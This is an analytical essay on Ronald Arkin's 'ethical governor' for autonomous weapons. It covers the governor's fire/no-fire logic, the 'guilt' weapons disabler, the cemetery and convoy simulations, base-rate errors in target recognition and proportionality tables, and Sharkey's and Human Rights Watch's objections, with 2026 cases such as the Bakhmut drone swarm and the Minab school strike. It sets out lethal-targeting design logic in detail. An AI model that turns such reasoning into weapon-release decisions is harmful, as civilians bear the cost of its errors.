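# Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and its critics: Noel Sharkey, ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

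## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether a robot may fire

The ethical governor is software that checks each attack an armed robot's control system proposes and blocks any that breaks a stored rule before the weapons can fire. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it in the late 2000s with US Army funding. He intended it for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He argued that such weapons might one day kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

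Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has been one of Ronald Arkin's most persistent critics. In 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and scholars. Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses around the world, publicly opposed "killer robots" in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has lobbied governments for a ban since 2013.

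Both sides argue from international humanitarian law, the laws of war, found chiefly in the Geneva Conventions, their protocols and customary rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and aim only at military targets, so they may fire on a gun crew but not on a farmer in the next field. It also protects soldiers who are hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, capture or wounds. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Bringing down a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof would break that rule, even though the sentry is a lawful target. Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, so an army may blow up a bridge that carries enemy supplies but may not burn the village beside it out of spite. Commanders add rules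 of engagement, which are orders on when and how troops may use force in a given mission.

### Why Arkin thinks a robot could do better

Arkin is "convinced that they can perform more ethically than human soldiers", though he does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle. Much of his argument is therefore about how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he relies on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About one in ten reported mistreating noncombatants, defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging Iraqi property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Asked whether they would report a comrade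 for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to have mistreated someone.

Arkin bases much of his case on what robots lack. They do not feel anger, fear or a wish for revenge. Because a robot need not protect itself, a commander can have it hold fire while a target's identity is in doubt and accept the loss of the machine if the target turns out to be hostile. A robot also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already believe, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects future robots to have better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, including radar that penetrates walls, and to combine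 data from many sources faster than any person could. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record what they do and report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter some of those crimes.

These reasons are not equally strong. Robots certainly lack fear and rage, but so do all machines. A Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, told the *New York Times* that robots do not get hungry, are not afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, replied that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. Removing rage from a weapon removes one cause of war crimes, but it does not give the weapon the judgement a soldier uses to decide whom to spare. The points about sensors and data are forecasts, and Arkin presents them as such.

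The survey also supports less than it first seems to. Most of what the troops admitted to was kicking, vandalism and a readiness to keep quiet about comrades. A check on weapon release would prevent none of that, although a robot that reports on its unit might. Arkin also cites a more relevant study of Vietnam veterans, in which all the men who had been in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. But those figures don't separate witnesses from killers, and neither study provides evidence about how a robot would behave. Sharkey accepts that some soldiers act badly and calls Arkin's concern well meant, but he would spend the money on better ethical training, closer monitoring and firmer accountability for soldiers.

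### From a label to permission to fire

The name comes from James Watt's governor, a mechanical device that kept steam engines within safe speeds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call their version a "bolt-on component" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. Another part of the robot chooses targets and proposes attacks, and the governor either passes each proposal to the weapons or replaces it with something harmless.

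For each candidate target, the robot's perception software must supply the governor with a label, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a number λ (lambda) that expresses how certain the label is. Before the mission, its planners set a threshold τ (tau) for each kind of label. Suppose the threshold for "combatant" is 0.9 and the software labels a distant figure a combatant with a certainty of 0.8. The label does not count, so the figure is not eligible for attack, but the robot may move to get a better view. Two robots with identical rules but thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95 would behave very differently, so the system's strictness depends heavily on the planners' choice. Arkin also assumes that the labels and certainties will be accurate, which he and his colleagues concede was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

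Next, the governor converts data from sensors, maps and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It reevaluates them every time the robot proposes an action.

The governor then compares the statements with its rules, which it keeps in two stores. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, and the design requires two-key permission to change them. Short-term memory holds the current mission's rules of engagement, which can be prohibitions or obligations. An obligation is an order to attack something, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Each rule can be marked active or inactive, so an operator can override it.

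The governor's checking loop runs only while the robot is authorised to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. The loop applies its tests in a fixed order.

1. Is the target's label certain enough? If not, the robot may not fire.
2. Is every active prohibition clear? A single one that applies is enough to stop the attack.
3. Does at least one active obligation require the attack? If none does, the robot carries on with its mission.
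4. Can the robot attack with an acceptable level of expected civilian harm? The software searches through weapons and release positions for the least harmful combination, and it refuses if even that one does too much damage for a target of that importance.

Writing F for the prohibitions and O for the obligations, the whole test comes to:

fire only if λ ≥ τ, and not (F1 or F2 or … Fn), and (O1 or O2 or … Om), and the expected civilian harm is acceptable

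If the program blocks an attack because the target has surrendered or is wounded, it changes the target's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take the target prisoner. In other cases, the robot reports which rule blocked the attack and plans again.

The governor lets a robot fire only if an obligation calls for the attack and no prohibition forbids it. The obligation is needed because the laws of war mostly specify what nobody may attack and leave open what anyone should attack. A robot with only prohibitions could fire on anything its programmers had not thought to protect. The prohibitions are needed too, because without them the robot would attack an enemy convoy wherever it met one, including outside the front door of a hospital. Requiring both makes holding fire the default. Writing for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin describes the obligation as one that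 a human commander supplies before the robot may attack (UNODA (2017)).

This means that a human has in a sense ordered each attack, but the commander ordered attacks on convoys in general and has not looked at this convoy. If the commander forgets to write an obligation, the robot does not shoot, but if a programmer forgets a prohibition, only the estimate of civilian harm can still stop the attack.

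### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin's team tested the prototype on a scenario loosely based on a real event. A drone armed with missiles and bombs flies a hunter-killer mission along a set path, with orders that let it attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. In the first zone it finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral. The drone's controller proposes an attack, because the designers had set it to attack any enemy it recognised so that the governor would have something to stop.

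The governor produces its statements. The target is inside the kill zone. The target has the right label with enough certainty. The target is a "muster", a gathering of troops. The target is near a cultural landmark. It then goes through the prohibitions. The rule against attacks outside the mission area does not apply, since the fighters are inside the zone. The rule that protects hospitals does not apply either. The rule on cultural property does, because its condition in the code reads:

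TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both halves are true, so the governor suppresses the attack, the drone resumes its flight, and the human commander receives a message that names the rule. The program does not go on to look for an obligation or estimate civilian harm.

The governor blocks the attack because the database lists a cemetery as cultural property, not because people are mourning there. If the same funeral were held in an open field inside the kill zone, the cultural rule would not apply. The gathering would still match the orders, and the governor would count any civilians present only at the last step, as expected casualties to set against the value of the target. A soldier might hold fire out of respect for the dead or from a sense that one does not bomb a funeral, whereas the prototype relies here on a list of protected places. The list did prevent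 the attack, and it would work just as well for a drone whose operators were exhausted or furious.

The rule's legal description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the code is more protective in one respect, because it forbids attacks on anything near that property. The programmers erred on the side of restraint here, but somebody had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark and what distance counts as near.

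All the tests of the governor were simulations. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) reported to the Army that the team had run its scenarios in MissionLab, the laboratory's own robot simulator. The weapon effects and the limits on civilian harm were hypothetical values, and the scenarios began with enemies that the drone had already identified correctly. The tests establish that the logic runs as written. They could not show that a real robot with this software would harm fewer civilians than a soldier would, and Arkin did not claim that they did.

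### "Guilt" and the quarrel over words

The governor acts before a shot. A companion component, which Arkin's team named the "ethical adaptor", acts afterwards. It keeps a running score that the team calls guilt. The score goes up when operators or friendly troops criticise the robot's performance, or when the damage after an attack exceeds what the robot's software had predicted, and it cannot go down during a mission. Arkin and colleagues give the central rule as:

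IF Vguilt > Maxguilt THEN Pl-ethical = ø

Vguilt is the robot's current guilt score, Maxguilt is a fixed limit, and Pl-ethical is the set of lethal actions the robot may take. As the score rises towards the limit, the robot loses the use of its weapons in stages, starting with the most destructive. Once the score passes the limit, Pl-ethical is empty and the robot may not fire again until people have reviewed the mission, though it can still do reconnaissance. An operator may be able to lift the restriction by explicitly taking responsibility for the override.

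One simulated mission shows how the score works. An unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb after its software has predicted no civilian harm. Ground troops then find two dead noncombatants, and the robot's sensors register bad damage to a civilian building. With no friendly casualties to count, the calculation is:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The software adds one point for each of the two deaths, 50 for harm to people beyond what it had estimated, and 25 for harm to buildings beyond its estimate. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance. The resulting score is 57.75, and the robot can no longer use its bombs. A second attack, with missiles, also kills more noncombatants than predicted. The score reaches its maximum of 100, and all the robot's weapons are disabled.

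The team acknowledged that it chose these weights arbitrarily, so the formula's structure is more informative than the exact figures. The two deaths contribute 2 of the 77 points inside the brackets, and the other 75 come from the failed forecast. If the software had correctly predicted both deaths and gone ahead anyway, its before-and-after comparison would have added no guilt. On a mission of high importance the discount falls to 0.5, and the same event scores 38.5. The score therefore depends far more on prediction error than on harm. That may be sensible in a safety cut-out, since a weapon whose predictions keep failing ought to stop firing, but it does not much resemble guilt.

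Sharkey's objection starts here. He compares the mechanism to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat at a set temperature just as the adaptor cuts off the weapons at a set score. Imagine, he writes, a care-home owner who lets elderly residents freeze to save money, until the law forces him to install a thermostat with a fixed safe setting. People made the moral decision, and nobody would call the thermostat ethical. He suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name for the guilt variable. (He is slightly unfair on one detail. He writes that the machine relies on human input to register violations, while in Arkin's design the robot also compares predicted with observed damage.)

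The underlying idea comes from Drew McDermott, a professor of artificial intelligence at Yale, who warned his field about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer calls a routine UNDERSTAND because he hopes it will understand, and he and his readers come to believe that it does. McDermott suggested calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes it understands. Sharkey argues that the words "guilt", "compassion" and "humane" may mislead lawmakers and generals in the same way, into thinking that a technical fix for the moral problems of robot warfare is close.

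A survey by Arkin's own group offers a little evidence that this dispute is about more than semantics. The group asked roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and members of the public about lethal robots. Arkin reported that respondents blamed robots less than any other party for lethal mistakes, yet 40% still held an autonomous robot responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. The survey closed in 2007, so Arkin's later vocabulary cannot have caused this result. But if so many people are already inclined to blame a machine, words like "guilt" will hardly discourage them.

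Sharkey also drew support from an unlikely source, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. In July 2012 the Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* cited Arkin's book and criticized the debate on "functional morality", the idea that robots themselves make moral decisions. Treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality, the Board wrote, "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement and ensuring operational morality". Operational morality means the professional ethics of the people who design, deploy and handle the robots. Sharkey and the Board agree on the vocabulary but on little else, and the Board's complaint is not an argument for a ban. Part of the complaint was that talk of robot morality makes people distrust unmanned systems, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems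 Urged* (2012) quotes the Board's advice that the department should "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

Arkin borrows from psychology because guilt leads people to change their later behaviour, and in *Moral Emotions for Robots* he wants a mechanism with the same effect. In a footnote to their paper, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner state that the guilt variable by no means implies that the robot feels guilt as a human might. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin writes that these systems "do not possess moral agency" and that a human must always bear the responsibility for their use. He describes his research there as "baby-steps" and makes no claim to a "fieldable solution". His stated goal is a robot that keeps to moral rules only within the narrow situations it was built for, without a person's full moral faculties. Wendell Wallach and Colin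 Allen's work led him to call this bounded morality. In 2017 he still put the use of ethical software in battle at "likely a decade or two away" (UNODA).

These statements show that Arkin does not think his robots have a conscience, but they don't fully answer Sharkey's complaint, which is about the impression readers are left with. Arkin told the Army that he was building an artificial "conscience", and the paper that disclaims real guilt in a footnote claims in its main text that a robot which strictly follows the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion". Sharkey replied that his refrigerator must be compassionate too, since it has never stopped his children from taking food. His argument about "guilt" and "compassion" seems stronger than Arkin's, but he is less careful when he criticizes the governor itself. He writes that it has no inference engine, but the prototype contains one,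 a small logic interpreter in the programming language Lisp.

McDermott's test of renaming a program's parts is still worth applying to the governor. The cemetery rule becomes something like "if G0034 and G0035, block the attack". The program runs exactly as before, and the drone still does not attack the funeral. Losing the name matters more for TargetDiscriminated than for "guilt", because TargetDiscriminated stands for the ability to recognise a lawful target, which the governor must get from other software.

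## Can a machine tell fighters from civilians?

The governor can protect civilians only if another program has correctly identified them. If that program mistakes a wedding party for a platoon, the governor will treat the guests as combatants, whom the robot has orders to attack, and will leave them out of its estimate of civilian harm.

### What Sharkey thinks robots lack

Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots lack three things they would need to respect distinction, one of which is adequate sensing. He wrote that cameras, infrared sensors, sonar and lasers may establish that something is a human being, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but British teenagers were evading surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. He added at a March 2014 meeting in Geneva, held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that automatic target recognition worked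 only on military objects in uncluttered places, such as tanks in the desert and ships at sea (ICRC, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2014).

Sharkey also thought that programmers had no usable definition of a civilian to give a robot. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in enough detail, but the laws of war don't describe a civilian in that way. Article 50 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighter. Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* points out that the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is therefore useless to a robot. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman call the lack of a usable definition "the more basic problem", ahead of poor sensors.

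The remaining gap is common sense. Sharkey gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A perfect rifle detector would mistake the children for fighters. He suspected that human-level discrimination, with the common sense it needs, "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no practical computer could ever do it. In a footnote he allowed that some "black swan event" might change his mind.

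Noel Sharkey uses the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it), to show how little existing weapons can distinguish. The Harpy detects a radar signal, checks it against a database and dives on the radar if it is not a friendly one. It has no way to tell a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one that somebody has put on top of a school.

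In the Harpy example, the enemy air-defence radar is arguably a lawful target even on a school roof, in which case the children underneath raise a question of proportionality. The example still shows that a weapon can identify an object correctly but fail to account for other facts that matter to the attack, such as the children's presence. The governor would do better than the Harpy here, provided that its map marked the school and its rules covered schools.

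Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that a soldier has to understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, and that this takes human emotion. In the report's example, two children are playing with toy guns close to a soldier, and their frightened mother runs up shouting for them to stop. The soldier could understand her fear and see that it is only a game, but a robot might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

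This example is weaker against Arkin than Human Rights Watch supposes. The soldier may be frightened too, and frightened soldiers sometimes shoot at what look like guns. A robot that its commander is willing to lose can wait until the mother arrives. Recognising fear also seems different from feeling it, since a vet can see that a dog is scared without being scared herself. The robot does need some way to work out that the guns are toys and that the woman is chasing her own children, possibly at dusk and from several hundred metres away. Human Rights Watch is right that this is hard, but the robot probably doesn't need emotion to do it.

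### The "back-end system" and Arkin's reply

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from systems others have yet to develop. It has no sensors of its own to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He was annoyed that two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had cited Arkin's work as an effort to capture distinction in algorithms. Sharkey wrote that Arkin was not researching distinction at all and had only suggested that machines would solve it one day.

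The charge is accurate, and Arkin had already conceded most of it. When he and his colleagues described the prototype in 2009, they called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research". They had not decided how the governor would combine evidence about a target, though they expected the method to be probabilistic.

The governor might make a robot with good recognition safer, but it gives no reason to expect good recognition. It is like a pharmacist who checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The check makes patients safer, but it relies on the doctor's diagnosis and is not evidence that the diagnosis is right. Arkin's larger claim, that robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, depends on both good recognition and the governor's check.

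Arkin replied to Sharkey and Suchman in the same journal two months later. He wrote that merely stating that nobody can build such systems "does not make it true", and that if it did, the world would have no supersonic aircraft or submarines. He listed the recognition of targets and of people who are hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve, and he expected success "but not soon and not easily". The two sides largely agreed about what robots could do in 2013 but disagreed about what later ones could do.

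Neither Arkin nor Sharkey had much evidence about what later machines could do. Arkin's aircraft example proves little, since engineers have also failed to build many things. Sharkey only suspected that the problem was intractable, and his suspicion is doubtful because human brains already tell children from soldiers quickly and fairly well. Some physical device can therefore perform whatever calculation this takes.

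Arkin (2015) wrote that if his fellow researchers declared that robots could never outperform soldiers, even in narrow situations, he would take them to be saying that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable. But someone can believe in very capable AI and still doubt that a drone can pick out an insurgent from the air, because intelligence does not supply facts that the camera does not capture.

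Arkin's more useful reply is bounded morality, which limits the robots to a few kinds of mission, such as room clearing, countersniper operations and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone like the one between the two Koreas. He would use them alongside soldiers in high-intensity wars between states, but not in counterinsurgency, where they would meet more civilians.

Some of these missions are more convincing than others. A robot could identify a sniper by the act of shooting. Few civilians enter the Korean DMZ, although a defector might. Room clearing looks like a poor choice because families shelter in rooms.

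Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who favours a ban for other reasons, thinks the general strategy is sound. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he concludes that confining the weapons to narrow domains may make recognition much easier, and that none of the objections he reviews proves that machines are inherently incapable of distinction. Outside such domains, however, a robot would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It would also have to recognise that in many places men carry guns as a matter of honour without being fighters, and that a tank in a playground may be decommissioned. He thinks using such weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

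Bounded morality also weakens Arkin's original argument. His evidence of soldiers' misconduct came from Iraq and Vietnam, where troops were often fighting insurgents among civilians, and he would now exclude robots from such wars. Robots that fight only in deserts and at sea may well obey the law, but they will replace few of the soldiers whose behaviour worried him.

### Recognition without a definition

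Sharkey's claim that there is nothing to code has held up badly. Nobody has written a usable definition of a cat either, yet software recognises cats in photographs. Engineers train a neural network on many thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The same method can produce a program that sorts the people in a drone's video into fighters and civilians, even though Article 50 defines civilians only by what they are not.

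Somebody still has to label the pictures used to train a network. People agree about cats, and they mostly agree about soldiers in uniform. Whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter depends on what he has been doing and for whom. The picture may not show that, so an analyst who labels him is often guessing, and a network trained on such labels will learn to repeat the wrong guesses along with the right ones.

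Learned recognition also takes away some of the governor's main attraction, which is that people can read its rules. Anyone can see what the cemetery rule forbids, but once a neural network decides whether TargetDiscriminated is true, half of that rule consists of weights that no lawyer can compare with Article 50. The network may have learned to treat grown men with long objects as fighters, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, "Many AI-enabled weapons are black boxes".

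Engineers can test a black box on sample scenes, but the results hold only for similar scenes. According to the ICRC meeting's summary, there were no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. Sharkey warned at the meeting that a clever enemy would soon learn to "game" the software into striking the wrong targets. These problems support a weaker version of his objection, that a machine can apply some rule for telling fighters from civilians but its owners may not know what the rule is until it fails. Soldiers can't fully state their own rules either, though a court can at least question them.

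### Five fighters in a crowd of a hundred

The law supports Arkin's suggestion that a robot should hold fire when unsure. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The governor is meant to follow this rule by using a certainty threshold, but the threshold is only as reliable as the recognition software's estimate of its own certainty.

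Suppose that 100 people are in a market square and 5 of them are fighters. The software is right 95% of the time when it looks at a fighter and 95% of the time when it looks at a civilian. On average it will produce:

fighters correctly flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

civilians wrongly flagged: 95 × 0.05 = 4.75

Software that rarely misclassifies any one person can still mistake many civilians for fighters when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. If a square holds 1,900 civilians and 100 fighters, software that misclassifies 5% of each group will flag 95 civilians and 95 fighters, so half of the people it flags as fighters will be civilians.

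Suppose the governor allows an attack only when its certainty that someone is a combatant is at least 0.9. If the engineers use the software's accuracy as its certainty, everyone it flags scores 0.95 and becomes eligible for attack, including the 4.75 civilians wrongly flagged. If they use the actual chance that a flagged person is a fighter, the score is only 0.5 and the robot holds fire. Calculating that chance requires a good estimate of how many fighters are in the square, which commanders often don't have.

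The software would have to be much more accurate to reach a true certainty of 0.9 in this crowd. If it still found 95% of the fighters, it could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 180. The software in the example wrongly flags one in 20.

A second look can also help, and Arkin's design allows for one by letting the robot move to get a better view. Before any look, the odds that a given person is a fighter are 1 to 19. Being flagged multiplies the odds by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), which makes them even. Being flagged again raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. But this assumes that the mistakes on the two looks are unrelated. A man with a folded umbrella over his shoulder may look armed from both sides, in which case the second look adds little information and the calculation overstates the odds that he is a fighter.

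The same software does far better against a column of troops. With 95 fighters and 5 civilians, it flags about 90 fighters and, on average, a quarter of one civilian, so fewer than 1 in 300 of the people it flags are civilians. This is a stronger argument for bounded morality than the ones Arkin gives, because it shows that the choice of mission can matter more than the quality of the machine. It also means that a good result from a desert exercise gives a commander little information about how the software would perform in a town.

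### What had changed by 2026

In an email that Human Rights Watch cited in its 2012 report, Sharkey estimated that human-like AI was at least 100 years away, if it ever came. In an article that year, he allowed that machines might gain limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. In a 2017 paper for UNODA, Arkin wrote that ethical software in battle was a "decade or two" away, which means between about 2027 and 2037. The forecasts are about different things, since Arkin's bounded morality never required human-like AI.

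A hundred years now looks far too long. General-purpose AI models can describe a photograph of a street, suggest what the people in it are doing and give reasons. Given a written account of the mother and the toy guns, they can explain that the children are playing and that the mother is afraid for them. That is a good part of what Sharkey meant by common sense, so his suspicion that it was intractable is now much less plausible. His complaint about sensors is also weaker, at least when the task is to find a person, a vehicle or a rifle in a clear picture.

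We can conclude much less about the battlefield. The written account of the toy guns already contains the words "toy" and "mother", but a robot would have to recognise the toys and the mother from moving shapes. Tests of language models have a similar limit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) assesses whether the targets these models choose comply with legal norms, including the rule that an attack must have a specific military objective. That is a sensible test of judgement, but a model could know that schools are protected and still fail to recognise that a building is a school.

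In at least one case, machines, once launched, have found and killed soldiers in war without further human action. Writing in November 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz described an attack about two years earlier in which a swarm of ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area.

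That is evidence that the sensors can find people, but not that they can tell fighters from civilians, because the people who selected the field had apparently done that in advance. Bounded morality might permit this if no civilians were there. But a weapon that kills everything in an area will also kill a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects him wherever he is. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Those deaths alone do not establish whether the software mistook the three for soldiers or was never designed to spare civilians.

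Militaries have more experience with AI systems that propose targets to people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examines early American use of such AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, its programme for AI in targeting, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), likewise reports no evidence of more accurate targeting. The software may not have caused the extra deaths, since the pace of strikes or the commanders' orders may also have changed. Still, the finding counts against the hope that better machine recognition will protect civilians by itself. It bears on Arkin's proposal only indirectly, because Maven is not an autonomous weapon with a governor.

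A recent failure to distinguish civilians from fighters occurred on 28 February 2026, when missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab during the first wave of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, killing at least 165 children, teachers and parents. According to Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System in that campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. But sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the mistake to people working from outdated information.

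Both sides can cite the Minab school strike. For Arkin, it is another case of humans failing to distinguish civilian from military targets, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) itself treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Semafor notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, which reviewers could have caught by comparing old images with current ones. Software is well suited to such comparisons, and requiring them before every strike might have saved the children.

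Sharkey and Suchman pointed out in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* that the Harpy's choice of targets is only as accurate as its database. Arkin's governor has the same weakness. If its map had still shown a military site at Minab, the rule protecting schools would not have applied, and a clearer camera image of the roof would not necessarily have changed that.

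## Can a machine weigh civilian deaths against military gain?

A robot that recognised everyone around it correctly would still have to decide how many civilians it may kill to hit a lawful target. Sharkey divides this decision into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that will harm the fewest civilians, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies attacking at all.

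Sharkey imagines an attack near a school with 200 children in it. Software that solves the easy problem might pick a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of one that kills all 200. That saves 150 children, but somebody still has to decide whether the target is worth killing the other 50. Sharkey wants an accountable commander to make that decision, drawing on experience and knowledge of the situation. He also asks whether a strike might backfire by upsetting the local population. That seems more a question of strategy than of law, since a lawful strike can still be a mistake.

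Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) bases a similar argument on the legal standard. Courts and armed forces ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided with the information the attacker had. The standard concerns the harm the attacker expected. Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch, gives the example of a strike that kills fifteen civilians when the attacker reasonably expected five. The attacker has not broken the rule if five deaths were not excessive for the expected gain.

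Human Rights Watch imagines an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, and a school bus may drive into the scene, so the aircraft has to keep revising its estimate of how many civilians will die. It also has to weigh those deaths against the military value of killing the leader, which differs from leader to leader and changes as the war goes on.

The risk to the school bus is the easier part of the example for a machine to assess. Arkin's governor repeats its checks every time the robot proposes an attack, and computers can update a count of people at risk faster than a pilot can, provided that the robot recognises the bus. The leader's value is harder to assess because it depends on who would replace him and how the war is going, and no camera can measure either.

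### The hospital, the apartments and the taxi

In Arkin's prototype, people rather than the robot score each target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table sets the most civilian harm the robot may cause at each score.

| Necessity score | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The table's values are placeholders, but its top score, 5, allows the highest category of harm. Unless "high" has an upper limit of its own, the table can never block an attack on a top-priority target. The law of proportionality does not exempt important targets in this way.

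The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would do so. It discards positions from which the strike would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital. For each remaining position it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, a total the team called "carnage", and keeps the position with the lowest figure. If the table allows that much harm, the robot fires. Otherwise the program tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left it blocks the attack.

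The team tested this on a small enemy convoy in the drone's second kill zone. A hospital stood just to the west of the convoy, a full apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone had orders to attack convoys, so the only remaining question was civilian harm. The planners knew of no high-priority targets in the area and had given these small enemy groups a score of 2, which allows a low level of civilian harm.

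The drone carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. In the prototype's invented figures, a missile has a 20% chance of destroying such a convoy and endangers noncombatants within 20 feet. A bomb has a 90% chance and endangers them within 2,000 feet, an area 10,000 times as large. The program started with the bomb. It rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartments. It then found a position from which the bomb would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

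A rule protected the hospital whatever the convoy's necessity score, but only that score protected the apartment building. If the convoy had scored 5 and every bomb position had endangered the apartments, the table would still have allowed the robot to drop the bomb.

The planners had scored the enemy groups they expected in the area, somebody had filled in the table, and the program checked that one possible death counted as "low", but nobody weighed the people in the taxi against this particular convoy. Sparrow lists what a permissible number of civilian deaths depends on: the military advantage, the weapons available, other ways to attack the target, other ways to achieve the same objective, and the consequences of not attacking now, including whether another chance is likely. The prototype searches the available weapons and takes the military advantage from the planners' score. It has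 no separate way to consider the other three factors.

### Stopping at the first acceptable weapon

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm when choosing weapons and methods. Schmitt reads this as a duty to choose the least harmful means that does not sacrifice military advantage, and he criticises Human Rights Watch for leaving this duty out of its report.

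Arkin's team describes a search that minimises civilian harm, but its published pseudocode does so only among the release positions for one weapon. Once it finds a weapon that falls under the ceiling, it stops. Suppose that bomb A has a 90% chance of destroying a target and will probably kill two civilians, while bomb B has an 88% chance and will probably kill none. If the table allows two deaths, the program releases A without ever examining B. A commander who knew about both bombs would struggle to defend that choice under Article 57. (Read literally, the pseudocode also compares the ceiling with the last position it tried instead of the best one, which is presumably a slip.)

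A programmer could easily make the software examine every weapon before choosing. It would then need some way to compare a lower chance of success with a lower risk to civilians. In the convoy scenario, firing all four missiles would have endangered far fewer people than one bomb. If each missile's success is independent of the others, the chance that at least one destroys the convoy is:

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

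That is well short of the bomb's 90%, so on Schmitt's reading the law probably would not require the missiles. But somebody must set a cutoff somewhere between 88% and 59%, deciding how much chance of success to give up to spare the people in the taxi. Solving the easy problem therefore takes some of the same judgment as the hard one whenever the safest weapon is not also the most effective.

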